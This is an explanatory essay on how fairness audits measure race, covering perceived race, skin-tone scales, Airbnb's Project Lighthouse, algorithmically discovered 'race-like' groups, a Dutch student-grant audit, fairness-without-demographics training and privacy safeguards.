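Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into employment law in 1991, and federal agencies can't repeal statutes, so a rejected job applicant can still sue over a hiring tool that has an unjustified racial effect. The agencies' retreat from enforcing disparate-impact rules matters more for schools, hospitals and transport agencies that receive federal money. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue to enforce those rules for such programs, so enforcement depended on the federal agencies that are now giving it up.

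The legal argument for race labels has therefore become weaker in some areas, but racial comparisons can still help to prove intentional discrimination, and New York City still requires them. The people whom Andrus and colleagues interviewed feared that finding a disparity would expose their companies to lawsuits. Lenders now have less reason to fear lawsuits from federal regulators, but they also have less reason to look for disparities, and the CFPB's new rules prohibit some of the programs they might have used to reduce any they find.

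## Alternative: measuring perceived race, skin tone and other specific attributes

Some researchers propose measuring whatever the suspected harm acts on, such as a name, an accent, skin tone or perceived race. Auditors could use these measures instead of the usual race label or alongside it. For example, a lender that suspects its loan officers of reacting to applicants' faces needs to know how those faces look to the officers. An applicant's self-identified race is only an indirect guide to that, and a software prediction of self-identified race is even less direct.

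### Race as a "bundle of sticks"

Sen and Wasow (2016) argue in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* that researchers should treat race as a collection of elements that they can study separately. A Vox summary, which Wasow (2015) reposted in *Race as a ‘Bundle of Sticks’ featured on Vox*, lists skin color, neighborhood, language and socioeconomic status among these elements.

In their lecture slides *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, Wasow and Sen (2025) describe three problems that the idea responds to. First, nobody can randomly assign a person's race. Second, almost everything else about a person, such as schooling or income, comes after race, so controlling for it may remove part of the effect under study. Third, racial categories are unstable. Single elements of race are easier to handle. For example, a researcher can change the name on a résumé even though nobody can change the applicant's race.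 Wasow and Sen call this approach a partial solution.

Sen and Wasow recommend two kinds of study. One exposes decision-makers to a racial cue, such as a name. The other compares people in the same racial group who differ in one element of race, such as skin tone. With the second kind, researchers can find unequal treatment that they would miss if they used a single race label. For example, Benthall and Haynes cite evidence that schools and the criminal justice system treat lighter-skinned Black people better than darker-skinned ones. The element that matters most varies by place. According to research that Sen and Wasow quote, in Haiti, where most people identify as Black, skin tone explains more economic variation than ethnoracial categories do, but the categories play a larger role in Guatemala.

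Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, suggest studying perceptions of race instead of race itself. A perception begins at a definite moment, such as when a loan officer first meets an applicant, which makes it easier to distinguish what came before it from what came after. Rose (2022) adds that researchers should measure how strongly differences in recorded traits affect perceived race. He calls this the racial "first stage".

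The first stage matters even in a simple test with names. According to Wasow and Sen's slides, about 90% of Americans called Washington are Black, compared with 75% of those called Jefferson and 0.2% of those called Krueger. If being perceived as Black lowers an applicant's chance of an interview by 10 percentage points, and recruiters guess race in line with these shares, replacing Krueger with Washington would lower the interview rate by about 9 points. Replacing it with Jefferson would lower the rate by about 7.5 points because Jefferson is a weaker cue, even though the recruiters discriminate equally in both tests.

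### Four tests of one hiring tool

In a hypothetical example, an auditor tests a hiring tool that scores résumés and recorded video interviews. The auditor prepares 1,000 fictional applications, then makes four altered copies of each, changing one element at a time.

| What the auditor changes | Original applications that advance | Altered applications that advance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surname, from Krueger to Washington | 40% | 40% |
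| Address, from a mostly White ZIP code to a mostly Black one | 40% | 33% |
| Accent, with a different speaker reading the same answers | 40% | 28% |
| Skin tone, by digitally altering the video | 40% | 39% |

The employer can now investigate two possible problems. The tool may be transcribing some accents badly, in which case better transcription would help, and there is probably no good reason for it to use addresses. A single Black–White gap among real applicants would not have revealed either problem. As Bogen notes, developers can also test a tool with fictional names before employers use it on real applicants.

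An auditor who changes one element at a time can miss harm from combinations. Suppose the tool advances anyone with at least 50 points, and takes off 3 points for the address and 4 for the accent. An applicant who starts with 55 points still advances after either change, but both together lower the score to 48. To catch this, the auditor would have to test all 16 combinations of the four changes. Such combinations are likely common among real applicants, because names, accents and addresses tend to go together.

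Kohler-Hausmann rejects the counterfactual model of discrimination and denies that tests like these isolate the effect of race. But Hanna and colleagues note that she thinks the tests can sometimes provide evidence for an ethical judgment about how a group is treated. Such evidence is often enough for an auditor. If an employer's tool gives identical answers lower scores because of an accent, the employer has a problem whether or not the accent is part of race.

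### Perceived race at Airbnb

Airbnb has measured perceived race on a large scale. Black travelers had complained under the hashtag #AirbnbWhileBlack that hosts turned them away, and in 2020 the company launched Project Lighthouse to measure such racial disparities in the United States. It developed the project with Color Of Change, a racial justice organization. Airbnb tells users that it measures perceptions because discrimination depends on them, whether or not they are accurate.

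Airbnb has people at an outside firm look at a user's first name and profile photo and decide what race the person appears to be. In *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*, Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022) explain that Airbnb did not let the firm use software because they thought algorithms for judging race from faces needed more scrutiny from civil rights and privacy groups. They had also found that methods without photographs, such as BISG, were not accurate enough.

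The system is meant to prevent anyone, including Airbnb, from building a list of users by race:

1. Airbnb counts how many of each guest's booking requests hosts accepted and rejected. It then blurs the counts until every combination applies to at least k guests, a standard called **k-anonymity**.
2. It gives each guest a random number and encrypts the names and photos so that only the outside firm can read them. Airbnb does not keep the link between the random numbers and the accounts.
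3. The firm returns a perceived race for each random number.
4. Airbnb adds these labels to the blurred counts. If all the guests with the same counts also have the same label, it changes one label at random. Otherwise, anyone who knew a guest's counts could work out the label.
5. Airbnb removes the random numbers and deletes the remaining data after 30 days.

For example, one guest might have one acceptance and one rejection, and another one acceptance and two rejections. With k = 2, Airbnb could record both as having one acceptance and 1.5 rejections. It might drop a guest with 11 acceptances because nobody else has a similar record.

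This privacy protection makes changes in the racial gap harder to detect. Basu and colleagues measured this effect by simulating experiments with 150,000 to 600,000 booking requests. Setting k at 5 or 10 raised the smallest change they could reliably detect by up to 0.25 percentage points, or 20%, and setting it at 100 raised it by 0.25 to 0.5 points. Larger samples can make up for this. The random changes in step 4 should also shrink the measured gap a little, because they move some guests into the wrong group.

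The published results cover the share of attempted bookings that succeeded. The 2021 figures come from a random sample of 750,000 requests.

| Perceived race of guest | 2021 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Asian | 93.4% | 95.7% |
| Latino or Hispanic | 93.4% | 95.8% |
| Other or unknown | 93.2% | 95.8% |
| Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |

These figures come from Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024). The company's original announcement gave the 2021 rate for Latino guests as 94.4%, probably by mistake, since Fortune (2022) also reported 93.4%.

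The gap in booking success rates between guests perceived as Black and those perceived as white fell from 2.7 percentage points in 2021 to 1.4 in 2023, a drop Airbnb describes as nearly half. The relative difference in failure rates shrank less. Bookings failed 46% more often for guests perceived as Black in 2021 (8.6% against 5.9%) and 37% more often in 2023 (5.2% against 3.8%). The 2024 update does not report margins of error or how often the people judging race agreed with one another.

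The gap also reflects factors other than hosts' reactions to a guest's race. Since about 2018, hosts have not seen a guest's photo until after they accept the booking, so the outside firm sees more than hosts do when they decide. Hiding the photos closed only about a fifth of the gap between Black and white guests. Most reservations go through Instant Book, which doesn't require a host's approval, but some hosts restrict it to guests with good reviews, and Airbnb found that guests perceived as Black or Latino had fewer reviews.

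Some of the gap could therefore arise without any host thinking about race. Airbnb accordingly tried to narrow it by making more guests eligible for Instant Book, helping more travelers get reviews and making pending requests harder for hosts to overlook. Measuring perceived race helped Airbnb find these problems, but the data can't show how much of the improvement came from hosts discriminating less.

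### Measuring skin tone

Skin tone is a natural attribute to measure for systems that work with light. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, so a patient's self-reported race is at best a rough guide to how well the device will work. Face-analysis software works from appearance alone.

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, made skin tone a standard measure in algorithmic fairness. They tested how accurately three companies' software classified gender in photographs of 1,270 members of African and European parliaments. The software was wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Hanna and colleagues report that Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin tone because racial labels are unstable, and credit them with shifting computer vision research away from racial categories.

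*Gender Shades* used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin by how it reacts to sunlight. Its six types range from very pale (I) to very dark (VI). The newer Monk scale, named after the sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten shades and covers a wider range of complexions. In 2023, Candice Schumann and colleagues at Google tested how well people apply it. Trained annotators generally matched an expert's ratings, but annotators' use of the scale differed systematically between regions of the world. The researchers advised having several people from different regions rate each image.

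Software can replace the annotators, but it is sensitive to lighting. A common method calculates the individual typology angle,

ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180 / π,

where L is the lightness of the skin in the image and b is how yellow it is. If L is 65 and b is 15, the angle is 45°, which the usual cutoffs class as light. If a dimmer photograph of the same person lowers L to 57, the angle falls to 25°, which counts as tan, two categories darker.

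### Race in the prompt, skin tone in the score

In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) use race labels and skin tone for different purposes in a study of image generators. They prompted the generators for portraits of people in 30 occupations. In high-status jobs, such as doctor, 69% of one model's portraits had Fitzpatrick type II skin and under 2% had types V or VI. In low-status jobs, types V and VI made up more than 48%. The model also tended to depict "a smiling person" with light skin and "a person suspected of a crime" with dark skin.

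To change the mix, Nizam and Davis divided the requests among more specific prompts, such as "a doctor who is Asian". They used race labels in the prompts because statistics about occupations are reported by race. They scored the results by skin tone because they don't think anyone can reliably tell race from a picture, and an invented face has no self-identified race to check against.

With equal numbers of prompts for each racial group, the share of high-status portraits with type II skin fell to 27%, and the share with types V and VI rose to 30%. The main score compares the portraits with an even split between light, medium and dark skin:

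error = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the share of portraits in each group and qᵢ is the target, here one third. The average error fell from 0.129 to 0.030. Three other models also improved. Results on the Monk scale were similar, which suggests that the findings don't depend on the Fitzpatrick categories, though poor lighting could still affect both.

But an equal mix of races need not produce an equal mix of skin tones. Suppose a generator produced equal numbers of White, Black, Asian and "other" people, exactly as instructed. If all the White people had light skin, all the Black people dark skin and everyone else medium skin, the split would be 25% light, 50% medium and 25% dark. The error would be 0.042, worse than the 0.030 that Nizam and Davis achieved. A good score therefore doesn't show that the racial mix matches the request. Nizam and Davis recognize that race and skin tone don't correspond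 exactly, and claim only that changing the prompts shifts skin tone in a predictable direction.

### Keeping race labels but recording more

Auditors can use more than one measure of race. Hanna and colleagues recommend collecting several where possible and treating the measurement of race as a research question in its own right. These measures would be much easier to interpret if auditors also noted who assigned each label, when and in what circumstances, as Benthall and Haynes propose. They think these notes could also reveal the politics behind a label, such as whether the person assigning it was following a one-drop rule.

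Here is what a record might look like for Ana Reyes, the fictional Dominican New Yorker, after she applies for a loan.

| Label | Who assigned it | When | Circumstances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hispanic | Ana | March 2, 2026 | Ticked on the application, from seven categories, with more than one answer allowed |
| Dominican | Ana | March 2, 2026 | Written in a blank space on the same form |
| Black | Loan officer | March 9, 2026 | Chosen from five categories after a short meeting, before the decision |
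| 92% Hispanic | Software | April 1, 2026 | Estimated from surname and address, using census tables |
| 6 on the Monk scale | Two outside annotators | April 3, 2026 | Average rating of a photograph taken indoors |

An auditor who suspects the loan officers of bias would start with the officer's label, which reflects what the officer saw before deciding. Ana's written answer is better for finding out whether the lender's advertising reaches Dominicans. The auditor would also need to know when each was recorded, because being refused a loan could change how an applicant answers.

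If the lender kept such records for everyone, an auditor could compare applicants who chose the same racial category but whom the officers perceived differently. If refusal rates differ between these groups, the officers' perceptions may be affecting decisions, though other differences between the applicants could also explain the gap. The auditor should choose the main comparison in advance, since a lender with five measures of race could otherwise publish only the result with the smallest gap.

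The obvious drawback is privacy. Benthall and Haynes warn that someone could always put racial data to racist use, and Ana's file holds five racial labels instead of one. Project Lighthouse takes elaborate steps to avoid having files like this. A reasonable compromise is to describe the procedure once for each batch of labels, for example "outside annotators, first name and photo, May 2026", and keep the details off individual records. This loses some information about unusual cases, but it would still have shown whether deputies or defendants chose the labels in the COMPAS data.

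### Objections to labeling people by appearance

Some critics who recommend these measures also warn against relying on them. Hanna and colleagues insist that phenotype is not race. A Black American and an immigrant from southern India may have the same Monk rating, yet a recruiter may treat them differently. A recruiter may reject a light-skinned Black applicant because of her name, which a skin-tone audit would miss. Skin-tone groups also can't replace the racial categories that New York City requires in audits of hiring tools. These are good reasons to use skin-tone measures only for questions about skin tone, such as whether a camera works equally well on light and dark skin.

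Perceived race is broader than a specific attribute such as skin tone, but it depends on the observer. Annotators may disagree with each other, as did classifiers trained on the face datasets Khan and Fu studied. Even when annotators agree, they may perceive people's race differently from the hosts or loan officers under study. Ideally, annotators would resemble these decision-makers and see the same information.

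Another objection is that people may not have consented to being labeled. Airbnb announced Project Lighthouse to its users in advance and includes eligible American users unless they turn off a setting, but many people never change their settings, so leaving it on is weak evidence of consent. Asking for permission first would be more respectful but could leave a small, unrepresentative sample. It is also hard to see how anyone could correct a perceived label. If an annotator took Ana for Black, the label accurately records that impression even if she objects. Bogen advises organizations to keep perceived characteristics separate from actual ones, which would at least prevent the annotator's guess from being recorded as Ana's actual race.

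The most serious historical objection is that sorting faces recalls physiognomy, the discredited practice of judging character from facial features, which helped promote scientific racism. Hanna and colleagues are particularly worried about datasets that record facial proportions, such as IBM's Diversity in Faces, because developers could use them to predict people's personalities or mental states. Rating skin tone to test a camera is very different from making such predictions, but a file of facial measurements can be kept after the audit it was made for. Deleting the data afterwards, as Airbnb does, reduces this risk.

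## Alternative: letting an algorithm find the groups

An auditor who measures skin tone or perceived race still decides in advance which groups to compare. To get out of their dilemma over racial categories, Benthall and Haynes suggest having an algorithm search for the groups a society has segregated. Auditors and developers would then use these "race-like" groups instead of race labels.

### Finding groups from where people live

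Sociologists often measure segregation with the dissimilarity index,

D = ½ Σ |wᵢ/W − bᵢ/B|,

where wᵢ and bᵢ are the White and Black populations of neighborhood i, and W and B are the totals for the city. The index is 0 if every neighborhood has the same mix and 1 if no neighborhood has both groups. To calculate it, someone must already have labeled everyone by race. Benthall and Haynes propose a method in which the labels come last:

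1. Record yes-or-no facts about each person's phenotype, class and ancestry. Photographs could supply the phenotype.
2. Average these facts for each census tract, a small area used in official statistics.
3. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of features that varies most between tracts.
4. Use those weights to give each person a score.
5. Choose a threshold, and put people above it in one group and everyone else in another.
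6. Use the result as the protected category, A, in any fairness criterion.

Here is an invented city with four tracts of equal size.

| | Dark skin | Low income | Foreign ancestry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tract 1 | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Tract 2 | 80% | 70% | 10% |
| Tract 3 | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Tract 4 | 20% | 30% | 10% |

The city averages are 50%, 50% and 10%. After subtracting them, the first component has weights of about 0.81 for dark skin and 0.58 for low income. Foreign ancestry gets no weight because it is the same everywhere. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, a person's score is

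0.81 × (dark skin − 0.5) + 0.58 × (low income − 0.5).

| Person | Score | Threshold −0.2 | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dark skin, low income | 0.70 | In | In | In |
| Dark skin, high income | 0.11 | In | In | Out |
| Light skin, low income | −0.11 | In | Out | Out |
| Light skin, high income | −0.70 | Out | Out | Out |

The protected group could therefore be all dark-skinned people, only poor dark-skinned people, or everyone except well-off people with light skin. Benthall and Haynes don't say how to choose the threshold. Picking the one that best reproduces official racial categories would require the race labels the method is supposed to replace.

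The results also depend on which kind of segregation is strongest. If the shares with foreign ancestry were 5%, 95%, 5% and 95%, the first component would consist of foreign ancestry alone, and the combination of skin color and income would become the second. Benthall and Haynes expect the later components to reflect other elements of racial segregation, but they don't say how many components a developer should protect.

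A second version of the method uses social networks, since people can live side by side and still not mix. For each pair of connected people, the developer adds their features together, then finds the component that varies most between pairs. The assortativity coefficient measures how segregated the resulting groups are:

r = (Σ eᵢᵢ − Σ aᵢbᵢ) / (1 − Σ aᵢbᵢ).

Here eᵢᵢ is the share of all ties that fall inside group i, and Σ aᵢbᵢ is the share of ties that would fall inside groups if people connected at random. With two equal groups and 80% of ties inside them, r is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.6.

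Benthall and Haynes had not implemented or tested either version, and nobody seems to have published an implementation since. They suggest collecting race labels along with the other features and checking how well the components match the labels. They accept that if the match is poor, critics could say the method doesn't address racial inequality. But they would also welcome a component that matches no official category, as a sign of discrimination that politics has overlooked.

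It is therefore unclear what result would count against the method. Rich and poor people live apart even in cities with little racial division. In those cities, the algorithm would simply find the poor. A better test would also check whether lenders or employers treat the discovered groups differently after accounting for income.

### Would race-like groups work as a replacement?

Hanna and colleagues like that the method fits its measure to a particular kind of inequality. But they think it would be a "grave error" to replace race with race-like categories while people still sort one another by race.

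Replacing the labels with the algorithm's groups could hide some unequal treatment, as the invented city shows. Suppose a lender refuses 30% of dark-skinned applicants and 10% of light-skinned applicants, whatever their income. Of all applicants, 40% have dark skin and low incomes, 10% have dark skin and high incomes, 10% have light skin and low incomes, and 40% have light skin and high incomes. With a threshold of 0.2, the protected group contains only the dark-skinned applicants with low incomes. The lender refuses 30% of them and 13.3% of everyone else, so an audit finds a gap of 16.7 percentage points instead of the 20-point gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned applicants. If the lender then lowers the refusal rate for the protected group, dark-skinned applicants with high incomes don't benefit, although they had been refused just as often.

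This is a good reason to keep race labels, but an auditor could compare the discovered groups as well as the usual ones. Doing so might reveal a disadvantaged group that no official category describes.

Hanna and colleagues also object that a measure built on spatial segregation may make little sense for criminal justice, education or employment. But they overlook the network version, and a developer could replace tracts with schools or workplaces. The objection is more convincing for policing and the courts. An officer who chooses which drivers to stop by looking at them is not responding to the combination of traits that best separates neighborhoods, and there is no obvious substitute for the tract in a study of sentencing.

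They still worry that people will read the new categories as race anyway, as journalists and civil rights lawyers did with Facebook's "ethnic affinity" groups.

Such a misreading could do more harm than the census categories do. With a threshold of 0.2, everyone in the protected group is poor by definition. A reader who mistook the group for "Black people" would see a statistic in which all Black people have low incomes. Building poverty into the category seems unwise if the aim is to stop people from thinking of race as natural.

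### Who decides which features are racial

Someone has to decide that phenotype, class and ancestry are the relevant features before the algorithm can find groups. Gamal (2026), in *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, argues that such decisions are political, even when they look technical. She writes about **racial proxies**, variables such as ZIP code that stand in for race in algorithms that don't use race directly. Nearly all data correlate with race to some degree, so a developer can't use correlation alone to decide which variables to worry about.

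American courts have not settled the question either. Gamal compares several cases:

- **Ancestry.** Hawaii let only descendants of people who lived in the islands in 1778 vote for the trustees of a state agency. The Supreme Court called ancestry a proxy for race, although some White people qualified and some other Polynesians did not.
- **Neighborhood and arrests.** A sheriff in the Chicago area kept people in jail after judges had granted them bail. A federal appeals court accepted neighborhood and arrest history as plausible proxies, but not the criminal charge, because nobody had explained how it worked as one.
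- **Hairstyle.** An employer withdrew a job offer from a Black woman who refused to cut off her locks. Another appeals court sided with the employer, on the ground that a hairstyle is not an immutable trait.

The reasoning in the hairstyle case would also rule out neighborhood, since people can move. Gamal concludes that judges rely on a racial "common sense" that they rarely explain, and that the law now lets programmers do the same.

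Benthall and Haynes's method has the same problem. Suppose the developer in the invented city also records who receives state benefits, and these are exactly the people with low incomes. The first component now has weights of about 0.70 for dark skin and 0.50 for each of the two measures of poverty. A dark-skinned person with a high income scores −0.15, and a light-skinned person with a low income scores 0.15. With a threshold of 0, adding this column alone moves the first person out of the protected group and the second into it.

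Gamal goes further and argues that the race label is itself a proxy. Officials have long used supposed proxies to decide what race people were. In the late nineteenth century, for example, census enumerators had instructions to classify people of mixed White and American Indian descent by the community they lived in.

This history is a problem for a statistical method that tries to remove race from a model. The developer trains the model with race as an input, to separate the effect of race from that of, say, neighborhood. When the model makes predictions, the developer gives everyone the same average value for race. Gamal objects that race and neighborhood are not separate if one has helped define the other. Benthall and Haynes could agree, since they also treat race as something assembled from other facts, but that makes the choice of facts even more important.

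The US government's settlement with Meta, Facebook's parent company, shows what can happen when a company makes the choice. The Justice Department sued in June 2022 over discrimination in housing ads and settled the same month. Meta agreed to remove targeting options "semantically or conceptually related" to protected groups and to show the government the names of new categories. Meta could still decide how to assemble those categories and keep the details confidential. Gamal thinks the settlement misidentifies the problem, because the harm comes from sorting people into groups with different opportunities, whatever the groups are called.

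She regards such sorting as a new form of racialization. That seems right for groups built from skin color and ancestry. The algorithm that Benthall and Haynes want to use for protection could also help an advertiser exclude people. Her claim is less convincing for many of Meta's categories, because Gamal's account of racialization involves traits that people regard as inherent and unchangeable, and few people think of an interest in cooking that way.

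Meta also promised to check who sees housing ads. It compares the people who see an ad with those eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery if the two groups differ too much by sex, age or race. It estimates race with BISG, so a company that builds its own categories by algorithm still uses the official ones to look for discrimination.

### A clustering audit of Dutch student grants

A Dutch audit offers some evidence on how well an algorithm can find a disadvantaged ethnic group without labels. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the agency that pays student grants, scored students on how likely they were to be living with their parents while claiming the higher grant for living away from home. The rules gave higher scores to vocational students, younger students and students who lived near their parents. Investigators used the scores to help decide whom to check. In 2024 the government apologized for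 indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background and announced €61 million in compensation.

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tested whether clustering could have revealed the problem. Unlike Benthall and Haynes's method, which looks for segregation, theirs looks for unequal treatment. It starts with all students in one cluster, finds the cluster in which treatment varies most, splits it in two, and repeats until further splits would make the clusters too small. Because a search for the worst-treated cluster will always find one, even if the differences are due to chance, they set aside 20% of the data to test whether the differences were real.

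They applied this to 214,599 students from 2014, using only education, age and distance from parents. They then estimated how many students in each cluster had a non-European background, meaning that the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe.

| Cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University students, typically far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
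| Largely students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More often vocational students near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The cluster with the most high-risk ratings also had the largest share of students with a non-European background. Holstege and colleagues present the method as a starting point for human experts, who would then have to decide whether the differences amount to discrimination.

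That modest claim is fair, but the test was easy. DUO's scores depended entirely on the three characteristics used for clustering, so some clusters would inevitably have many more high-risk ratings than others. An auditor without ethnic data would have learned that DUO targeted vocational students who lived near their parents, which was already clear from its rules. The evidence of a link to migration background came from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office.

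The cluster would also make a poor substitute for an ethnic label. The estimates imply that only about 14,000 of the roughly 41,000 students with a non-European background were in the high-risk cluster. If DUO had corrected its treatment of that cluster alone, it would have missed roughly two-thirds of the students it had discriminated against as a group.

### Training a model to protect unnamed groups

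Other researchers change how a model learns instead of finding groups first. Ordinary training minimizes the average error, so a model can do badly for a small group and still have a low average error. **Worst-case training**, or distributionally robust optimization, is meant to keep the error low for any group above a certain size. A developer needs to know how small such a group might be, but not who is in it.

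Suppose a model makes 150 mistakes among 1,000 people, and the smallest group worth protecting is 20% of the population. The worst conceivable group of 200 contains all 150 mistakes, an error rate of 75%. Training tries to bring that figure down. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use a smoother version of this idea, which gives more weight to people for whom the model does badly. They minimize

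max E_Q[loss], over all reweightings Q of the data within distance r,

where r = (1/α − 1)² and α is the share of the smallest group. For a group of 20%, r is 16. For a group of 5%, it is 361, so the model has to guard against far more extreme reweightings.

They prove that the average loss of any group of at least that size can't exceed this worst case. The guarantee is most useful when the model's errors differ much more between groups than within them. If mistakes are scattered evenly across racial groups, training focuses on a "group" made up only of hard cases.

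Hashimoto and colleagues were mainly concerned with products that lose dissatisfied users. In their simulation with two equal groups, a model trained the ordinary way was at first about equally accurate for both. Then, by chance, slightly more members of one group left. This gave the model less data about that group, and its errors drove more of them away. After 500 rounds, almost none of that group remained. Worst-case training prevented this in their examples, and it improved minority users' satisfaction with a text autocomplete system. But they don't consider it suitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions. In lending, the method treats a wrongly approved borrower and a wrongly refused one alike if the model's loss is the same, even though only the second was denied a loan.

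**Adversarial reweighting** is meant to focus training on mistakes that form a pattern rather than on scattered ones. In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) train two models against each other. The first makes predictions, and the second, called the adversary, gives more weight to the kinds of people for whom the first does badly. The adversary uses each person's features and true outcome, but not their race. The first model then learns from the reweighted data, and the two take turns. Nobody has to specify the groups or their sizes, but the adversary can only help a group that it can identify from the features and outcomes.

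They tested the method on data on income (Adult), law school admissions (LSAC) and the COMPAS defendants. They used race and sex labels only to check the results. The figures below are AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the outcome than to a randomly chosen person without it.

| Dataset | Training | Everyone | Worst-off group | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
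| Adult | Ordinary | 0.898 | 0.867 | 0.031 |
| Adult | Adversarial | 0.907 | 0.881 | 0.026 |
| LSAC | Ordinary | 0.813 | 0.790 | 0.023 |
| LSAC | Adversarial | 0.823 | 0.798 | 0.025 |
| COMPAS | Ordinary | 0.748 | 0.674 | 0.074 |
| COMPAS | Adversarial | 0.743 | 0.658 | 0.085 |

Performance for the worst-off group improved in two datasets, but the gap between that group and everyone else shrank in only one. This is consistent with the method's aim of raising the lowest performance rather than equalizing groups. The table is weak evidence about race, because the worst-off group could be one defined by sex.

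Lahoti and colleagues offer two explanations for the COMPAS result: the records of who reoffended are unreliable, and race is hard to predict from the other data. A simple model predicted race correctly 61% of the time in COMPAS, compared with 90% in Adult and 94% in LSAC. These percentages are hard to compare without knowing the size of the majority in each dataset, since always guessing "White" would be right 90% of the time in a dataset that is 90% White. The NeurIPS *Meta Review* (2020), a summary of the reviewers' opinions, called a clear explanation of the COMPAS failure critically important because many researchers use the data as a benchmark.

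A company without race labels would not know whether its data was more like Adult or COMPAS. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge this. Their method can train a model without labels, but checking whether it has helped a racial group still requires labels for at least some people.

Some newer methods create substitute groups during training. *Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients* (2024) describes methods that cluster people and then give small clusters more weight. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) trains a model to sort people into groups, along with a separate predictor for each group. Its theoretical analysis compares the learned groups with those defined by the real sensitive attribute, because a predictor that is fair to the learned groups may not be fair to the real ones.

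**Multicalibration** takes a different approach and requires a long list of groups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced it as a stronger form of calibration. The developer lists many overlapping groups, such as renters under 30 or people with short credit histories. For every group S on the list and every score v, the average outcome must be close to the score:

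|E[Y | person in S, score = v] − v| ≤ α,

where α is now a small tolerance. The original algorithm looks for violations and patches them. Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants with a score of 0.6 repay, but among the 300 renters only 135 do, or 45%. The algorithm lowers the renters' score to 0.45. The other 465 repayments came from 700 people, so it can raise their score to 0.66, and then it checks every group again.

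Each patch also makes the model more accurate. Moving the 300 renters from 0.6 to 0.45 cuts their total squared error by 300 × 0.15², or 6.75. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a developer can therefore protect many groups without increasing expected loss, though the model becomes more complex.

If race is not among the inputs, multicalibration protects a racial group only to the extent that groups on the list happen to match it. Even with race on the list, some disparities would remain. The lender with 2,000 old loans has scores that are calibrated for both races, but if it relied on them, it would refuse reliable Black borrowers more often than reliable White ones. Adding finer groups to the list might help the lender find the reliable borrowers among those with low scores, but multicalibration does not guarantee that the gap would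 close.

Multicalibration may not need a special procedure either. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites experiments in which ordinary calibration methods sometimes produced better multicalibration than setting aside part of the data for a separate patching step. One of these methods, isotonic regression, adjusts scores without reversing the order of any two people and uses no group information.

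## Alternative: giving communities control and studying racism directly

An auditor who lets an algorithm find the groups still decides which features it may use and what counts as unfair treatment. Andrus and Villeneuve want the people in the data to have a say in those decisions. Other critics would focus less on sorting people by race and more on examining the institutions that treat them unequally.

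### The risks of collecting race data

Discussions of these risks usually focus on privacy. Anyone who obtains a person's race label can use it to discriminate against them, and data can also reveal things people chose not to disclose. For example, an agency can use country of birth, spoken language and contact lists to help infer who is in the country illegally. Andrus and Villeneuve add that consent offers limited protection, since people often accept a company's terms only because they see no reasonable alternative.

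People can also end up with the wrong label. A clerk **miscategorizes** a Black applicant by recording her as White when a suitable category was available. A form **misrepresents** an Egyptian American if it has no category that suits him, such as Middle Eastern.

Organizations may also use data for purposes that nobody agreed to. In 2019 the US government developed PATTERN to help match federal prisoners with rehabilitation programs by estimating how likely they are to reoffend. In March 2020 the Bureau of Prisons was told to use the tool to help decide whom to send home during the COVID-19 pandemic.

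Some risks affect whole groups, including people who never shared any data. For example, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement bought phone location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants. Fear of exposure can also change how a community behaves. Far fewer people shared their HIV status on the dating app Grindr after learning that the company had passed this information to analytics firms.

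An audit can also misrepresent a group, for instance by encouraging readers to see racial differences as natural. A company that holds all the data can decide for itself what counts as bias. Insurers did something similar with "actuarial fairness", the idea that each person should pay for their own risk. They used group statistics to defend charging some groups more, a practice others might call discrimination.

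The cases involving prisons, immigration and Grindr show that sensitive data can spread or be put to new uses. None of them began with data a company had collected for a fairness audit, so they don't show how often this happens to audit data.

### Encryption protects answers without improving them

Andrus and Villeneuve distinguish two ideas of privacy: whether anyone can link data to a particular person, and whether people can control what data exist about them and how others use that data. Encryption and anonymization mostly protect the first.

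Differential privacy is a good example. It adds random noise to results so that they reveal very little about whether any one person took part. Formally, a procedure M is differentially private if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

for every set of possible results S and any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing one person can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely.

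Suppose 1,000 loan applicants tick "White" on a form with no Middle Eastern box. The lender refuses 40 of the 100 who have Middle Eastern origins and 90 of the other 900. An encrypted audit will report 130 refusals, and a differentially private audit might report 127 or 133. Both keep each applicant's answer secret, but neither can show that the lender refused applicants with Middle Eastern origins four times as often as the rest.

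The noise can also make refusal rates for small groups less accurate. An error of five people changes the rate by half a percentage point in a group of 1,000, but by 10 points in a group of 50.

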